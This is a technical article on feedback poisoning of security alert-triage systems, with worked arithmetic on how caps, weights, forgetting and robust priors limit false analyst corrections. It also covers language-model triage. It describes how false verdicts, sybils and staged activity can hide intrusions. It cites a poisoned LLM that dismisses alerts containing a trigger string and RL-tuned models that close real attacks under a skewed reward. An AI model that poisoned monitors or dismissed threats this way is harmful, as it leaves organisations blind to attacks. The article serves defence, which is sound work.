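# Feedback poisoning in systems that learn from analyst corrections, and how caps, weights and audits limit the damage

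## Who supplies the corrections, and how false ones get in

Some systems learn from corrections. A person judges an output, for instance by marking a warning as a false alarm, and the system uses that judgement to change its later output. Mail filters learn from people who report spam, and some chatbots learn from thumbs up and thumbs down. In feedback poisoning, an attacker supplies false corrections, or leads other people to give them, until the system behaves as the attacker wants. Security monitoring is a natural place to begin, because its analysts have an opponent who would gain from false corrections.

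### Why security systems learn from analysts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. Detection software compares activity with a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches, such as a login from an unusual country or a connection to an address with a bad reputation. Junior ("tier 1") analysts look at each alert, close it if it is harmless and otherwise escalate it to senior colleagues. This sorting, called triage, is slow. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's SOC, where analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of the time deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

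Very few alerts come from true attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, measured the alerts of one working SOC and found that about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, had a link to a true attack. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. The main reason is that hostile events are rare. Suppose that a network produces a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and that a very good detector catches all ten and misjudges only one harmless event in a thousand. It still raises about 1,000 false alarms along with the ten true ones. Rule-writers add to the load when they match some general characteristic of malicious behaviour in the belief that this widens coverage. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that such rules significantly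 increase analysts' unnecessary work. Other alerts are correct but still useless, as when a rule finds an outdated version of Java that the organisation has decided to live with.

*CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the retailer Target as a consequence of this kind of overload, since security products raised alerts that were lost in the noise. Every verdict an analyst gives is a labelled example that takes no extra work to collect, so training classifiers on past triage decisions has become common. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) presented one such system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*. According to *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025), AACT reproduces analysts' decisions, dismisses clearly benign alerts without human help and moves critical ones up the queue.

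### From one click to the next score

In a simple invented example of the feedback loop, a company's software raises an alert whenever a program copies many files to an outside address. An analyst opens one of these alerts, finds a backup job and clicks "false alarm". The system stores the verdict with the analyst's account name and the features of the alert, adds it to earlier verdicts on alerts of the same kind, and recalculates how often that kind turns out to be an attack. This rate is the learned prior, which is what the system expects of a kind of case, based on past corrections, before it looks at the evidence of the new case.

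A new system has no corrections to learn from, so its designers choose a starting belief and how much weight it carries against real corrections. For example, they might assume that one such alert in ten is an attack and give that belief the weight of twenty past cases, two attacks and eighteen false alarms. The number of imaginary cases, here twenty, is called the pseudo-count. When the backup job adds one false alarm, the estimated chance of an attack falls from 2/20 to 2/21.

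The next alert brings evidence of its own. Say that the company has never before contacted the outside address, and that this is twenty times as common in attacks as in harmless copying. The system combines prior and evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because on that scale a prior and independent evidence add up. A prior of 10% is −2.20, the evidence is ln 20 or +3.00, and the sum of 0.80 converts back to a probability of 69%. If the system shows analysts everything that scores 50% or more and closes the rest, this alert reaches a person. One correction barely changes that, but many do:

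| "False alarm" verdicts so far | Learned prior | Prior in log-odds | Score of the new alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | −2.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 9.5% | −2.25 | 68% |
| 10 | 6.7% | −2.64 | 59% |
| 23 | 4.7% | −3.02 | 49% |
| 180 | 1.0% | −4.60 | 17% |

After the twenty-third verdict, the system closes an alert with exactly the same suspicious address without showing it to an analyst, whether the earlier verdicts were true or false. Unless somebody samples the closed alerts, no later correction can contradict those verdicts.

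Working systems are usually less transparent than a count. Ndichu and colleagues list random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, as common choices, with analysts' earlier decisions among the inputs. Some designs also apply each verdict to many events at once. DeepCASE, a 2022 system in their survey, clusters similar sequences of events and asks analysts to label the clusters. This reduced workload by about 90% in its evaluation, but a wrong label on a cluster applies to every sequence in it.

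### Four routes for false corrections

The most direct way to submit false corrections is through an analyst's account, used by a thief or a dishonest analyst. An attacker gains more from a run of false corrections than from closing a single incriminating alert, because the corrections keep hiding similar events after the attacker has lost the account. Many people can have this access. The SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had ten to twenty student analysts at any time, each of whom stayed for a year or two. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders among the plausible poisoners and annotation pipelines among their targets. None of the four cases in its summary involves a SOC analyst, however, so the argument for taking this route seriously rests more on the access analysts have than on known incidents.

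Other systems pool verdicts from customers or the public. A security provider may let one client's dismissal of an alert lower the score of similar alerts for all its other clients, and a mail provider may likewise use one user's spam reports to filter other users' mail. An attacker then doesn't need to steal access, because they can sign up as a customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) records attacks on services that learn from what outsiders send them, including Gmail's spam filter and the virus-sharing service VirusTotal.

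A large pool offers some protection as long as its accounts belong to different people. A sybil is one of many false identities run by a single attacker, who could submit the twenty-three corrections in the example by signing up twenty-three times where accounts are free. Sybils undermine two of the most natural defences, caps and weights. A cap is a fixed limit on how far corrections can move the prior, in total, per period or per source. A per-source cap limits the influence of each account but not the number of accounts. A weight is the factor by which one source's correction counts, and designers often base it on that source's past accuracy. Weights do better against sybils if newcomers start near zero, but then corrections from honest newcomers barely count either. Sybils are a minor worry for a SOC that creates accounts only for its own staff.

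The last route requires no dishonest analyst or stolen account. An attacker who plans to copy files out of the company at night first arranges several weeks of harmless copying that triggers the same rule. The analysts investigate, find nothing and click "false alarm", and each time they are right. Their corrections are accurate but misleading about the theft that follows. A check on the analysts' honesty or accuracy would find nothing wrong.

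Analysts can also start to make real mistakes, since people seem to get worse at recognising what they rarely see. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier laboratory studies. In one, participants' ability to detect malicious emails declined logarithmically as such emails became rarer. In another, by Dutt and colleagues in 2012, one group trained on simulated alarms that were 52% genuine and another on alarms that were 12% genuine. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% genuine, and the first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. An attacker who floods the queue with harmless alerts makes genuine ones rarer, as they were in the second group's training. It is hard to say how strong the effect would be in a real SOC, because even 12% is more than a thousand times the rate that Yang and colleagues measured.

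There is also some evidence from practice, though its quality varies. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts resort to blanket suppression rules and to skimming alerts by severity. A blanket rule is about the largest false correction one person can make. In *Hacking the Human-in-the-Loop*, a training session for practitioners, McWhorter claims that attackers already inject false positives and exploit fatigue so that analysts' own decisions degrade the model. The session's announcement cites no incident, so the claim remains a practitioner's opinion.

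### What the attacker wants

An attacker may submit false corrections to suppress true alerts, so that an intrusion passes unnoticed, or to cause false ones, so that the system treats something harmless as hostile. False alerts can send a competitor's newsletter to the spam folder or make a firewall block a business partner. Ndichu and colleagues consider a missed threat far worse than a false alarm, because a missed threat can do unlimited damage while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. That is fair for a system that only sorts a queue, but it understates the harm of false alarms when the system blocks things automatically. It also overlooks that extra false alarms help an attacker hide.

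Either aim can be broad or narrow. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the system worse at everything, so its owners will probably notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on chosen cases and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. Alert triage is unusually exposed to targeted poisoning because true attacks can be so rare. If one alert in ten thousand is a true attack, a system that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time, so one more missed intrusion would barely change its accuracy. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which a team at a critical-infrastructure operator adopts a language model to filter its alerts. The model saves more time than the team spends verifying it, but it dismisses any alert that contains a certain string. The model already had this bias when the team adopted it, but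 false corrections about a single kind of alert could create a similar one.

### Feedback poisoning in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Feedback poisoning has no separate entry but is a form of data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data. Submitting false verdicts is label flipping, which means inserting examples with wrong labels. When the false corrections come from honest analysts, the attack is closer to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples and somebody else labels them. The taxonomy counts indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability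 and targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity.

The taxonomy fits imperfectly in one respect, because it separates a training stage from a deployment stage, while a system that learns from corrections trains during deployment. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss real incidents, in which the attackers acted after release and relied on continuous updates.

Two related attacks work without teaching the system anything false. Evasion alters a case so that an already trained model misjudges it. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads, and it works because the model receives its owner's instructions and outsiders' data through the same channel.

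The taxonomy also shows that researchers have mostly studied clean-label targeted attacks, in which the attacker does not control the labels. They focused on this harder version because an attacker who controls labels can easily insert several wrongly labelled examples for the model to learn. Yet the stolen login, the false customer and the sybil all give the attacker control over labels. The closest research may be on subpopulation poisoning, which changes the verdict on a whole group of similar cases. The number of poisoned examples it needs is proportional to the size of the group, so a rare kind of alert can be poisoned with few examples. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks in general notoriously hard to defend against, and they cite an impossibility result for subpopulation poisoning.

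*REFINE* (2026), a framework that improves a triage agent from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts, explicitly assumes that nobody manipulates those decisions. It also treats disagreement between analysts as a legitimate difference in standards, which is realistic but would let a false correction pass as an honest one. Test labels taken from the same stream of verdicts cannot expose the false ones. That requires a trusted set of cases whose true labels were established independently of the ordinary flow of corrections. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) built a similar set of 1,247 alerts for an evaluation. It replayed recorded logs, matched the resulting alerts to annotated attack events, and kept the labels where the agent under test could not reach them. A SOC has no such annotations for its own live traffic, so its analysts would have to spend hours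 producing them.

For any design that learns from corrections, the question is how much a given number of false ones can change, and how much limiting that change slows learning from honest ones. In the file-copying example, 23 false corrections were enough to hide an attack. If the designers raise the pseudo-count from 20 to 200 and keep the starting belief at one in ten, the attacker needs 221. But if the rule is simply a bad one, honest analysts must also dismiss 221 of its alerts, instead of 23, before the system stops showing them.

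## A worked design: an alert score with a capped and weighted prior

A larger pseudo-count means an attacker needs more false verdicts, but a cap sets a limit that no number of them can pass. There are several ways to build a cap, and the following example compares them using invented numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

### The score without a cap

This example uses a rule that raises an alert when an administrator's account logs in from a new device. As in the file-copying example, the system adds the evidence and the learned prior in log-odds and closes the alert if the resulting probability is below 0.5. The designers start the prior at five malicious and five benign pseudo-counts. Honest analysts then add twenty verdicts of each kind, which makes 25 malicious cases out of 50, a prior of 0.5 and log-odds of zero. Real rules produce a far higher share of false alarms, but an even prior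 keeps the example simple because the score depends only on the evidence until somebody tampers with the verdicts.

An attacker now steals an analyst's account and marks 950 alerts from this rule as benign. The prior falls to 25/1,000, or 0.025, which is −3.66 in log-odds. When the attacker later logs in with a stolen administrator's password, the evidence alone gives a probability of 0.9, or +2.20 in log-odds. The sum is −1.47, a probability of 0.19, so the system closes the alert. Just 201 false verdicts would have been enough, because evidence of 0.9 means odds of nine to one, and the system closes the alert once benign cases outnumber malicious ones by more than that.

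### Which alerts a capped prior can flip

Suppose the designers allow corrections to move the prior by at most 1 in log-odds from its starting value. The alert whose evidence gives a probability of 0.9 then scores 2.20 − 1 = 1.20, a probability of 0.77, so an analyst sees it. The first 43 false verdicts move the prior to the cap, and the other 907 have no effect. But if an alert's evidence gives a probability of only 0.67, its score falls to 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, a probability of 0.42, and the system closes it.

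The general result takes only a few lines. Write x for the log-odds of the evidence, s for the shift that corrections have produced, C for the cap and t for the threshold, with the starting prior at zero. The system shows the alert if x + s ≥ t, and s always lies between −C and C. If x is greater than t + C, the sum stays above the threshold even at s = −C, so no set of corrections can hide the alert. If x is less than t − C, no set of corrections can make it appear. Corrections can therefore flip only those alerts whose evidence lies within C of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this band of alerts is as follows:

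| Cap C | Evidence of the alerts that corrections can flip | False "benign" verdicts that use up the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 478 |

The result holds wherever honest analysts have left the prior. If their verdicts had raised it to +1, an attacker could drag it down to −1, a shift of twice the cap, and the band would still be the same. The band does change with the threshold, so if a SOC closes only alerts below 0.2, a cap of 1 would let an attacker hide those with evidence between 0.2 and 0.40.

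The band also gives designers a way to choose C. They can take a trusted set of confirmed attacks, score each on its evidence alone, and count how many fall between the threshold and the upper edge of the band. If six attacks in a hundred score between 0.5 and 0.73, then with a cap of 1, false corrections can suppress the alerts for at most those six. The estimate is only as good as the set, and it assumes that the attacker cannot alter the evidence. If an intruder makes a login look more ordinary, so that its evidence score drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the login falls inside the band, and 43 false verdicts are then enough to suppress the alert.

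The starting value also has to stay fixed. If the designers measure the cap from yesterday's prior, it limits only the speed of the attack, and a patient attacker can shift the prior a little every day.

### Clipping the log-odds

The simplest cap clips the log-odds at fixed bounds. Engineers who build maps for robots have done this for years. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, describe mapping software that divides space into small cubes and stores, for each cube, the log-odds that something occupies it. Every laser measurement adds to this number or subtracts from it, within limits:

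new value = max(min(old value + measurement, upper bound), lower bound)

Without the bounds, a robot that has measured a cube as empty a thousand times would need a thousand contrary measurements to detect a chair placed there. Hornung and colleagues adopted clipping to make the map adapt quickly and use less memory. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) describes clipping as part of the standard implementation in robotics, used for numerical stability. None of these reasons involves an attacker. The use of clipping in robotics shows that it takes little computation and works at scale, but not how well it works against someone who chooses the measurements.

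The designer of an alert score must also choose where to clip. OctoMap clips the running total, which discards whatever lies beyond the bound. A security system could instead store every verdict, compute the prior from the full counts and clip it only when scoring an alert. Corrections can flip the same band of alerts either way, but recovery is much slower with full counts. The 950 false verdicts remain in the record after the attack, so analysts must enter 334 correct "malicious" verdicts before the prior begins to leave its bound, whereas with a clipped total the first correct verdict moves it.

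A clipped total recovers quickly, but an attacker can also reverse it quickly. If each verdict moves the total by 0.1, twenty false verdicts carry the prior from +1 to −1, even after thousands of honest ones, so whoever votes last has the advantage. Full counts make a long honest history harder to overturn. They also let the owners delete a stolen account's verdicts and recompute the prior, which a clipped total allows only if the system also keeps a log. Full counts therefore seem the better choice for a security system.

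### A limit for each source

A per-source cap counts at most m verdicts from each account, however many it submits. If account i has submitted nᵢ verdicts, the total that counts is

min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + min(n₃, m) + …

With m = 5, the thief's 950 verdicts count as five. The prior becomes 25/55, or 0.45, and the alert with evidence of 0.9 still scores 0.88. Ten such accounts lower the prior to 25/100, or 0.25, and 41 are enough to hide the alert. The attacker must now collect accounts instead of verdicts, which is a real obstacle only where fake accounts (sybils) are hard to create.

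The cap also limits honest analysts, so the forty honest verdicts in the example must now come from at least eight people. In a team of three, where one account belongs to the thief, the two honest colleagues can contribute only ten verdicts between them. If these split evenly, the record has ten malicious and ten benign cases, including the pseudo-counts, and the thief's five false verdicts lower the prior to 10/25, or 0.40. The thief does more damage in the small team because the cap discards most of the history that would have outweighed the false verdicts.

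The two caps work well together. With a limit of five verdicts per account and an overall limit of 1 in log-odds, an attacker needs nine accounts to reach the overall limit, and adding more has no further effect.

### Forgetting old verdicts

Designers can also limit how long a verdict counts. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to rate traders in online markets from r good and s bad reports. The expected chance of good behaviour is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), a pseudo-count estimate with one imaginary report of each kind. Because traders change, older reports fade. Each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a forgetting factor L between 0 and 1, so after n reports of the same kind the effective number is

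1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L)

This total never exceeds 1/(1 − L). At L = 0.9 the limit is ten reports, so even a trader with a flawless record can't be rated above 11/12, or about 0.92. Jøsang and Ismail also worked through the case of a trader who receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. The lower L was, the sooner the rating settled at a new level and the less extreme that level was.

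In the alert example, L = 0.98 gives a memory worth fifty verdicts. If only the verdicts fade and the ten pseudo-counts stay, the honest verdicts have almost no weight left after the 950 false ones, and the prior is 5/60, or 0.083. That is well above 0.025, but the alert with evidence of 0.9 still scores only 0.45, so the system closes it. Fading also makes the alert easier to hide, with 138 false verdicts instead of 201, because each false verdict also erases part of the honest record.

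Verdicts fade as new ones are entered, so an attacker can push out the honest ones by entering many false ones. Fading verdicts by calendar time would prevent this, but a rule that seldom fires would lose its history between alerts. Forgetting is mainly useful after an attack, since false verdicts fade without anybody having to find them. At L = 0.98, each false verdict loses almost two thirds of its weight once honest analysts have entered another fifty verdicts.

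### Power priors and coarsened posteriors

Statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use an old data set that may not match the new one. A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability that a given parameter value assigns to them, to an exponent a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior for the new analysis ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) explains that an exponent of 1 gives the old data full weight and an exponent of 0 ignores them. For yes-or-no data like verdicts, the exponent a₀ multiplies every count. With a₀ = 0.1, the twenty honest "malicious" verdicts count as 2 and the 970 "benign" ones, honest and false together, count as 97. Adding the pseudo-counts gives a prior of 7/109, or 0.064, and the alert scores 0.38. A fixed exponent discounts the verdicts without capping their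 total weight, so the attacker can still succeed but needs 561 false verdicts instead of 201.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the exponent that gives the best predictions on average. For N old observations, a model with d parameters, and a mismatch D between the old and new distributions, it is

a₀ = d/(2ND + d)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The old data then count as a₀N observations, and this number never exceeds d/(2D), however large N is. For a single probability, d is 1. If the old rate was 0.45 and the true one is 0.5, D is about 0.005 and the entire history should count as at most a hundred observations. In the poisoned example, the stored verdicts are 2% malicious while the true rate is 50%. D is then about 0.59, and all 990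 verdicts together should count as roughly one observation. Reznik also shows that giving a large mismatched history full weight leads to far worse predictions than using no history.

The formula gives the exact weight for a poisoned record, but only if the true rate is already known. A rough estimate of that rate is enough, because doubling the best exponent reduces accuracy very little, but the estimate has to come from a trusted set. Statisticians sometimes choose the exponent by checking whether old and new observations agree, but a patient attacker can defeat that check by poisoning both.

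Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the suspicion that something has slightly corrupted the data. They ask what follows if the true data are merely close to the observed ones. The answer, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately the ordinary calculation with the likelihood raised to the exponent

a/(a + n)

where n is the number of observations and a expresses how much corruption to tolerate. The exponent shrinks as data accumulate, whereas earlier power methods kept it fixed. The effective sample is n × a/(a + n), which always stays below a.

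Miller and Dunson illustrate this with coin tosses. To tolerate a distortion of about two percentage points in the share of heads, they set a = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. They then simulated a fair coin whose corrupted record showed 51% heads. The ordinary calculation eventually put the probability of a biased coin close to 1, while the coarsened one still gave a fair coin the higher probability. When the record showed 56% heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened calculation also came to favour a biased coin. They say the main disadvantage is that the result is vaguer than necessary if the data are cleaner than expected.

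With a = 40 in the alert example, the 990 verdicts have an effective weight of 38. The prior is 0.12, the alert with evidence of 0.9 scores 0.55, and an analyst sees it. The coarsened posterior acts as a cap, so no number of additional false verdicts would hide the alert. If the effective number of verdicts can never exceed E, the worst case is five malicious pseudo-counts against 5 + E benign ones, so the prior can move by at most ln(1 + E/5) in log-odds. At E = 40 that is ln 9, exactly the evidence of a 0.9 alert. To match a cap of 1, E would have to be 8.6, which is a very short memory, though with pseudo-counts of fifty and fifty it could be 86. The formula also applies to forgetting, with E = 1/(1 − L).

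| Design | Prior after 950 false verdicts | Score of the alert with evidence 0.9 | False verdicts that hide this alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.025 | 0.19 | 201 |
| Log-odds clipped at ±1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | no number is enough |
| Five verdicts per account, one account | 0.45 | 0.88 | impossible with fewer than 41 accounts |
| Forgetting factor 0.98 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 138 |
| Power prior, exponent 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.38 | 561 |
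| Coarsened posterior, a = 40 | 0.12 | 0.55 | no number is enough |

The table depends on the settings, and a shorter memory or a smaller *a* would make the results look better. Whatever the settings, a fixed exponent sets no limit, and a per-source cap sets one only if the number of accounts is limited. Clipping is useful in practice because designers can read the band of exposed alerts directly from the setting.

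Miller and Dunson had small accidental corruption in mind, and their exponent treats every observation alike, so it reduces the influence of honest verdicts along with false ones. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) describes a later method that gives each data point its own weight. That method can't help if the system stores only counts, because all "benign" verdicts are then indistinguishable. It needs information that distinguishes them, and the obvious candidate is who gave each verdict.

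### Weighting accounts by their accuracy

If several people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with a known probability p, how much should each vote count? Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, build on an answer that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. The weighting with the fewest errors is

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

The weight is the log-odds that the voter is right. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they chose. A voter with 95% accuracy has a weight of ln 19, or 2.94, and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. The more accurate voter counts about seven times as much.

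Accuracy weights make careless or random verdicts nearly harmless, but they also make a good analyst's account more useful to an attacker. Suppose the honest analysts in the example are 80% accurate and each of their verdicts has a weight of 1. Hiding the alert with evidence of 0.9 then takes 684 false verdicts from a stolen account with 60% accuracy, but only 95 from one with 95% accuracy. The designers can limit the damage by applying the per-source cap after the weights. If each account's total weight is capped at 5, even the best analyst's stolen account can't bring the prior below 0.45.

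The proof applies to several people judging the same alert. This design uses the weights to count verdicts on different alerts, a plausible extension that the theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that under this assumption each person's weight depends only on their own competence. Ten accounts controlled by one attacker violate the assumption completely, and colleagues who copy each other's verdicts violate it to some extent.

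A harder problem in practice is that nobody knows p. If an account has been right in three checked cases out of three, its estimated accuracy is 100% and its logarithmic weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich consider a cautious weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which can never exceed 0.5. It has weaker guarantees and can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. They also calculate how many checked cases are enough to estimate the logarithmic weights reliably. For ten analysts with 95% accuracy, about 12,000 checked verdicts per analyst are enough to be 95% certain that every weight is within 0.5 of its correct value. That figure is very conservative. An ordinary statistical approximation suggests a few hundred per analyst, which is still a lot of independent checking for a SOC.

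Pseudo-counts prevent infinite weights. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, three correct verdicts out of three give 4/5, or 80%. Eighteen out of eighteen give 19/20, or 95%, which an attacker could reach on easy alerts unless the system makes influence slow to earn. Jøsang and Ismail use a gentler weight that can never exceed 1. A good report counts as 0.63 if it comes from someone with five good marks and no bad ones, 0.29 from someone with three of each, and nothing from a newcomer. They assume that nobody can change identity, so they claim no protection against sybils.

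Alert triage has one more trap. Like a system that closes every alert, an analyst who clicks "false alarm" on everything can be 99.99% accurate. Their weight would be ln 9,999, or 9.2, three times that of a careful analyst with 95% accuracy. To avoid this, the system must measure accuracy on attacks and on harmless alerts separately, and weight a "benign" verdict by

ln(chance of saying "benign" when the alert is benign / chance of saying "benign" when it is malicious)

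An analyst who clears every alert has a probability of 1 of clearing either a harmless alert or an attack, so their weight is zero. An analyst who clears 95% of harmless alerts and 5% of attacks still gets a weight of ln 19. Measuring how often an analyst clears attacks requires testing them on confirmed attacks, and a SOC has very few of those.

### When several caps add up

Real systems rarely learn about rules alone. They may also learn that a certain server produces many false alarms, or that a certain user often works at odd hours. Suppose the rule, the host and the user each have a prior capped at 1. Log-odds add up, so the three priors can together lower a score by 3, which divides the odds by e³, or about 20. An alert with evidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, so its score can fall to 0.49, and the system closes it. Adding the host and user priors widens the band of exposed alerts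 from 0.27–0.73 to 0.05–0.95, even though each cap looks strict on its own.

The attacker doesn't need three times as many false verdicts to exploit all three priors, because a false verdict on an alert from the right rule, host and user counts in all three records. If each record starts at 25 cases of either kind, the same 43 verdicts use up all three caps. This weakness is partly a modelling mistake, since priors should be added together only if they rest on independent information, and here they rest largely on the same verdicts.

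The remedy is to clip the sum of the priors' shifts to ±1, which returns the band to 0.27–0.73. The clip also protects against a risk that designers can easily overlook. Without it, adding a fourth prior, for example for the country of the login, would increase the exposure even though no single cap had changed.

### What the caps cost, and how to make them uneven

A cap limits true corrections as much as false ones. Suppose the login rule is badly written and only one in a thousand of its alerts is an attack. Honest analysts dismiss hundreds of them, and without a cap the prior would sink to −6.9. With a cap of 1 it stays at −1, the same value as for a rule that is right one time in five. An alert with evidence of 0.75 still scores 0.52 and reaches an analyst, although its true probability is about 0.3%. The only remedy is to repair or retire the rule, a change that a second person can review.

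Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the detection systems of a very large technology company. A set of detection rules found 69% of the attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. A second version learned during a warm-up period which rules fired on the harmless activity of which machines and people, and suppressed those combinations. False alarms fell to 62 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only to 60%. This suppression amounts to an unlimited downward shift of the prior, so a strict cap would prevent much of the reduction in false alarms. However, Canale reports that for types of attack new to the system, tuning cut the share found by two thirds. Since this was a simulation with unusually complete logs, the size of these effects in a real SOC is uncertain.

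Designers can reduce this drawback by making the cap uneven. If a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, they might let "benign" verdicts lower the prior by at most 0.5 and "malicious" ones raise it by up to 2. False "benign" verdicts could then hide only alerts with evidence between 0.5 and 0.62, while analysts who have just recognised a new attack could bring up similar alerts with evidence as low as 0.12. OctoMap's bounds are also uneven, at −2 for an empty cube and 3.5 for an occupied one, and an "occupied" measurement adds 0.85 while an "empty" one subtracts only 0.4. A cube at the empty bound therefore becomes an obstacle after three contrary measurements, while one at the occupied bound takes nine to clear. Hornung and colleagues chose these values by experiment to suit laser scans of mostly static surroundings, but the values are also cautious for a robot that must avoid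 collisions.

The uneven cap leaves more room for an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. Designers of a system that blocks traffic automatically may therefore want the tighter limit on "malicious" verdicts instead.

Some alerts are too serious to leave to any learned score, so the designers can list classes that the system must always show to a person, such as the deletion of backups or a new administrator account on a central server. Canale's recommended pipeline has a similar rule. A fixed policy sends every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to the analysts before a language model can close it. In three simulated runs, 80% of the attacks that the pipeline detected reached the analysts regardless of what the model decided. The policy doesn't help with attacks that never get a high score, and the pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back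 from tuning.

The definition of such a class must depend on facts that neither corrections nor the attacker can change. Canale's risk score does not fully meet this condition. It divides the weight of each signal by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day that the rule fires. This is a sensible way to discount noisy rules, but an attacker who could trigger a rule ninety times a day with harmless activity would cut its weight to a tenth. That might keep the real attack's score below 0.9 without any action by an analyst. A list of named actions and servers is cruder but harder to influence.

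The list also has to stay short. If a class on it produces a hundred alerts a day, no more reliable than the average Yang and colleagues measured, analysts will see about one true attack every hundred days and may well start to skim the alerts. For classes outside the list, the designers can accept a looser cap if somebody re-reviews a random sample of the closed alerts.

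## Language-model triage that learns from analysts' verdicts

Every cap in the worked design limits a number, either a count of verdicts or a shift in log-odds. Some newer triage systems keep no such number and instead use a large language model that reads the alert, looks up the machine and the user, and recommends dismissing or escalating the alert. Such a system can learn from an analyst's correction by changing the text the model reads before it judges the next alert.

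### Corrections as text and as training data

Suppose an analyst dismisses an alert about files copied to an outside address and adds the remark "this is our backup provider". A system with a memory saves the remark. When a similar alert arrives, the system finds the closest saved remarks and gives them to the model along with the new evidence. In other systems, a second model reads a batch of past verdicts, looks for mistakes caused by the first model's standing instructions, and rewrites those instructions. A SOC can also fine-tune the model by training it further on past alerts and verdicts, so that the corrections change its internal weights.

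In the login example, the first false "benign" verdict moved the prior by 0.04 in log-odds, and no later verdict could move it by more. A remark's effect has no such fixed limit. "Copies to this address are harmless" might change nothing, or it might reverse the model's verdict on every alert that mentions the address, depending on the wording, the model and the other remarks it is given. Ten copies of the remark don't have ten times the effect of one. Designers can limit the length of a remark or the number each analyst may save, but a single short remark can still apply to many alerts.

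Designers could instead cap the learned text's effect on the model's output. The system would score each alert twice, with and without the learned text, and clip the difference between the scores as it would clip a learned prior. This doubles the number of model calls and only works if the model's probabilities are informative. Canale fine-tuned a small open model for triage and found that it gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because every training example used that value. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

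Fine-tuning is the hardest form of learning to inspect, because the corrections leave no text to read. It can also go wrong when every label is correct. Canale trained the small model on simulated alerts with true labels, then tested it on ten types of attack left out of the training. The model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks after one pass through the examples, and 13% after a second pass. Six runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, started from the one-pass model and produced models that wrongly closed between 43% and 86%. Closing a false alarm scored +1, closing an attack scored −1, and sending an attack to a person scored +0.5. Under these rules, closing an alert has the higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%, and Canale suggests that this may explain the increase. If a SOC's fine-tuned model starts to dismiss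 new attacks, that alone does not show that somebody fed it false verdicts.

### How REFINE learns from verdicts

*REFINE*, by two researchers at Baidu and one at East China Normal University, describes a system that rewrites its own instructions. The instructions are a document, called a "skill", that contains core principles, a triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The system treats analysts' ordinary decisions to dismiss or escalate as the correct answers.

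For each type of alert, the system draws an evolution set of 100 past alerts from a recent period. Threats are rare, so the system includes all it can find from that period, up to half the set. A model writes a first skill from the whole set. The triage agent then applies the skill to batches of five alerts, prioritizing missed threats and then false alarms. Another model uses the agent's reasoning and the verdicts to revise the skill, up to three times per batch. The system keeps a revision only if it catches more of the batch's threats than before, or catches the same number and improves overall accuracy.

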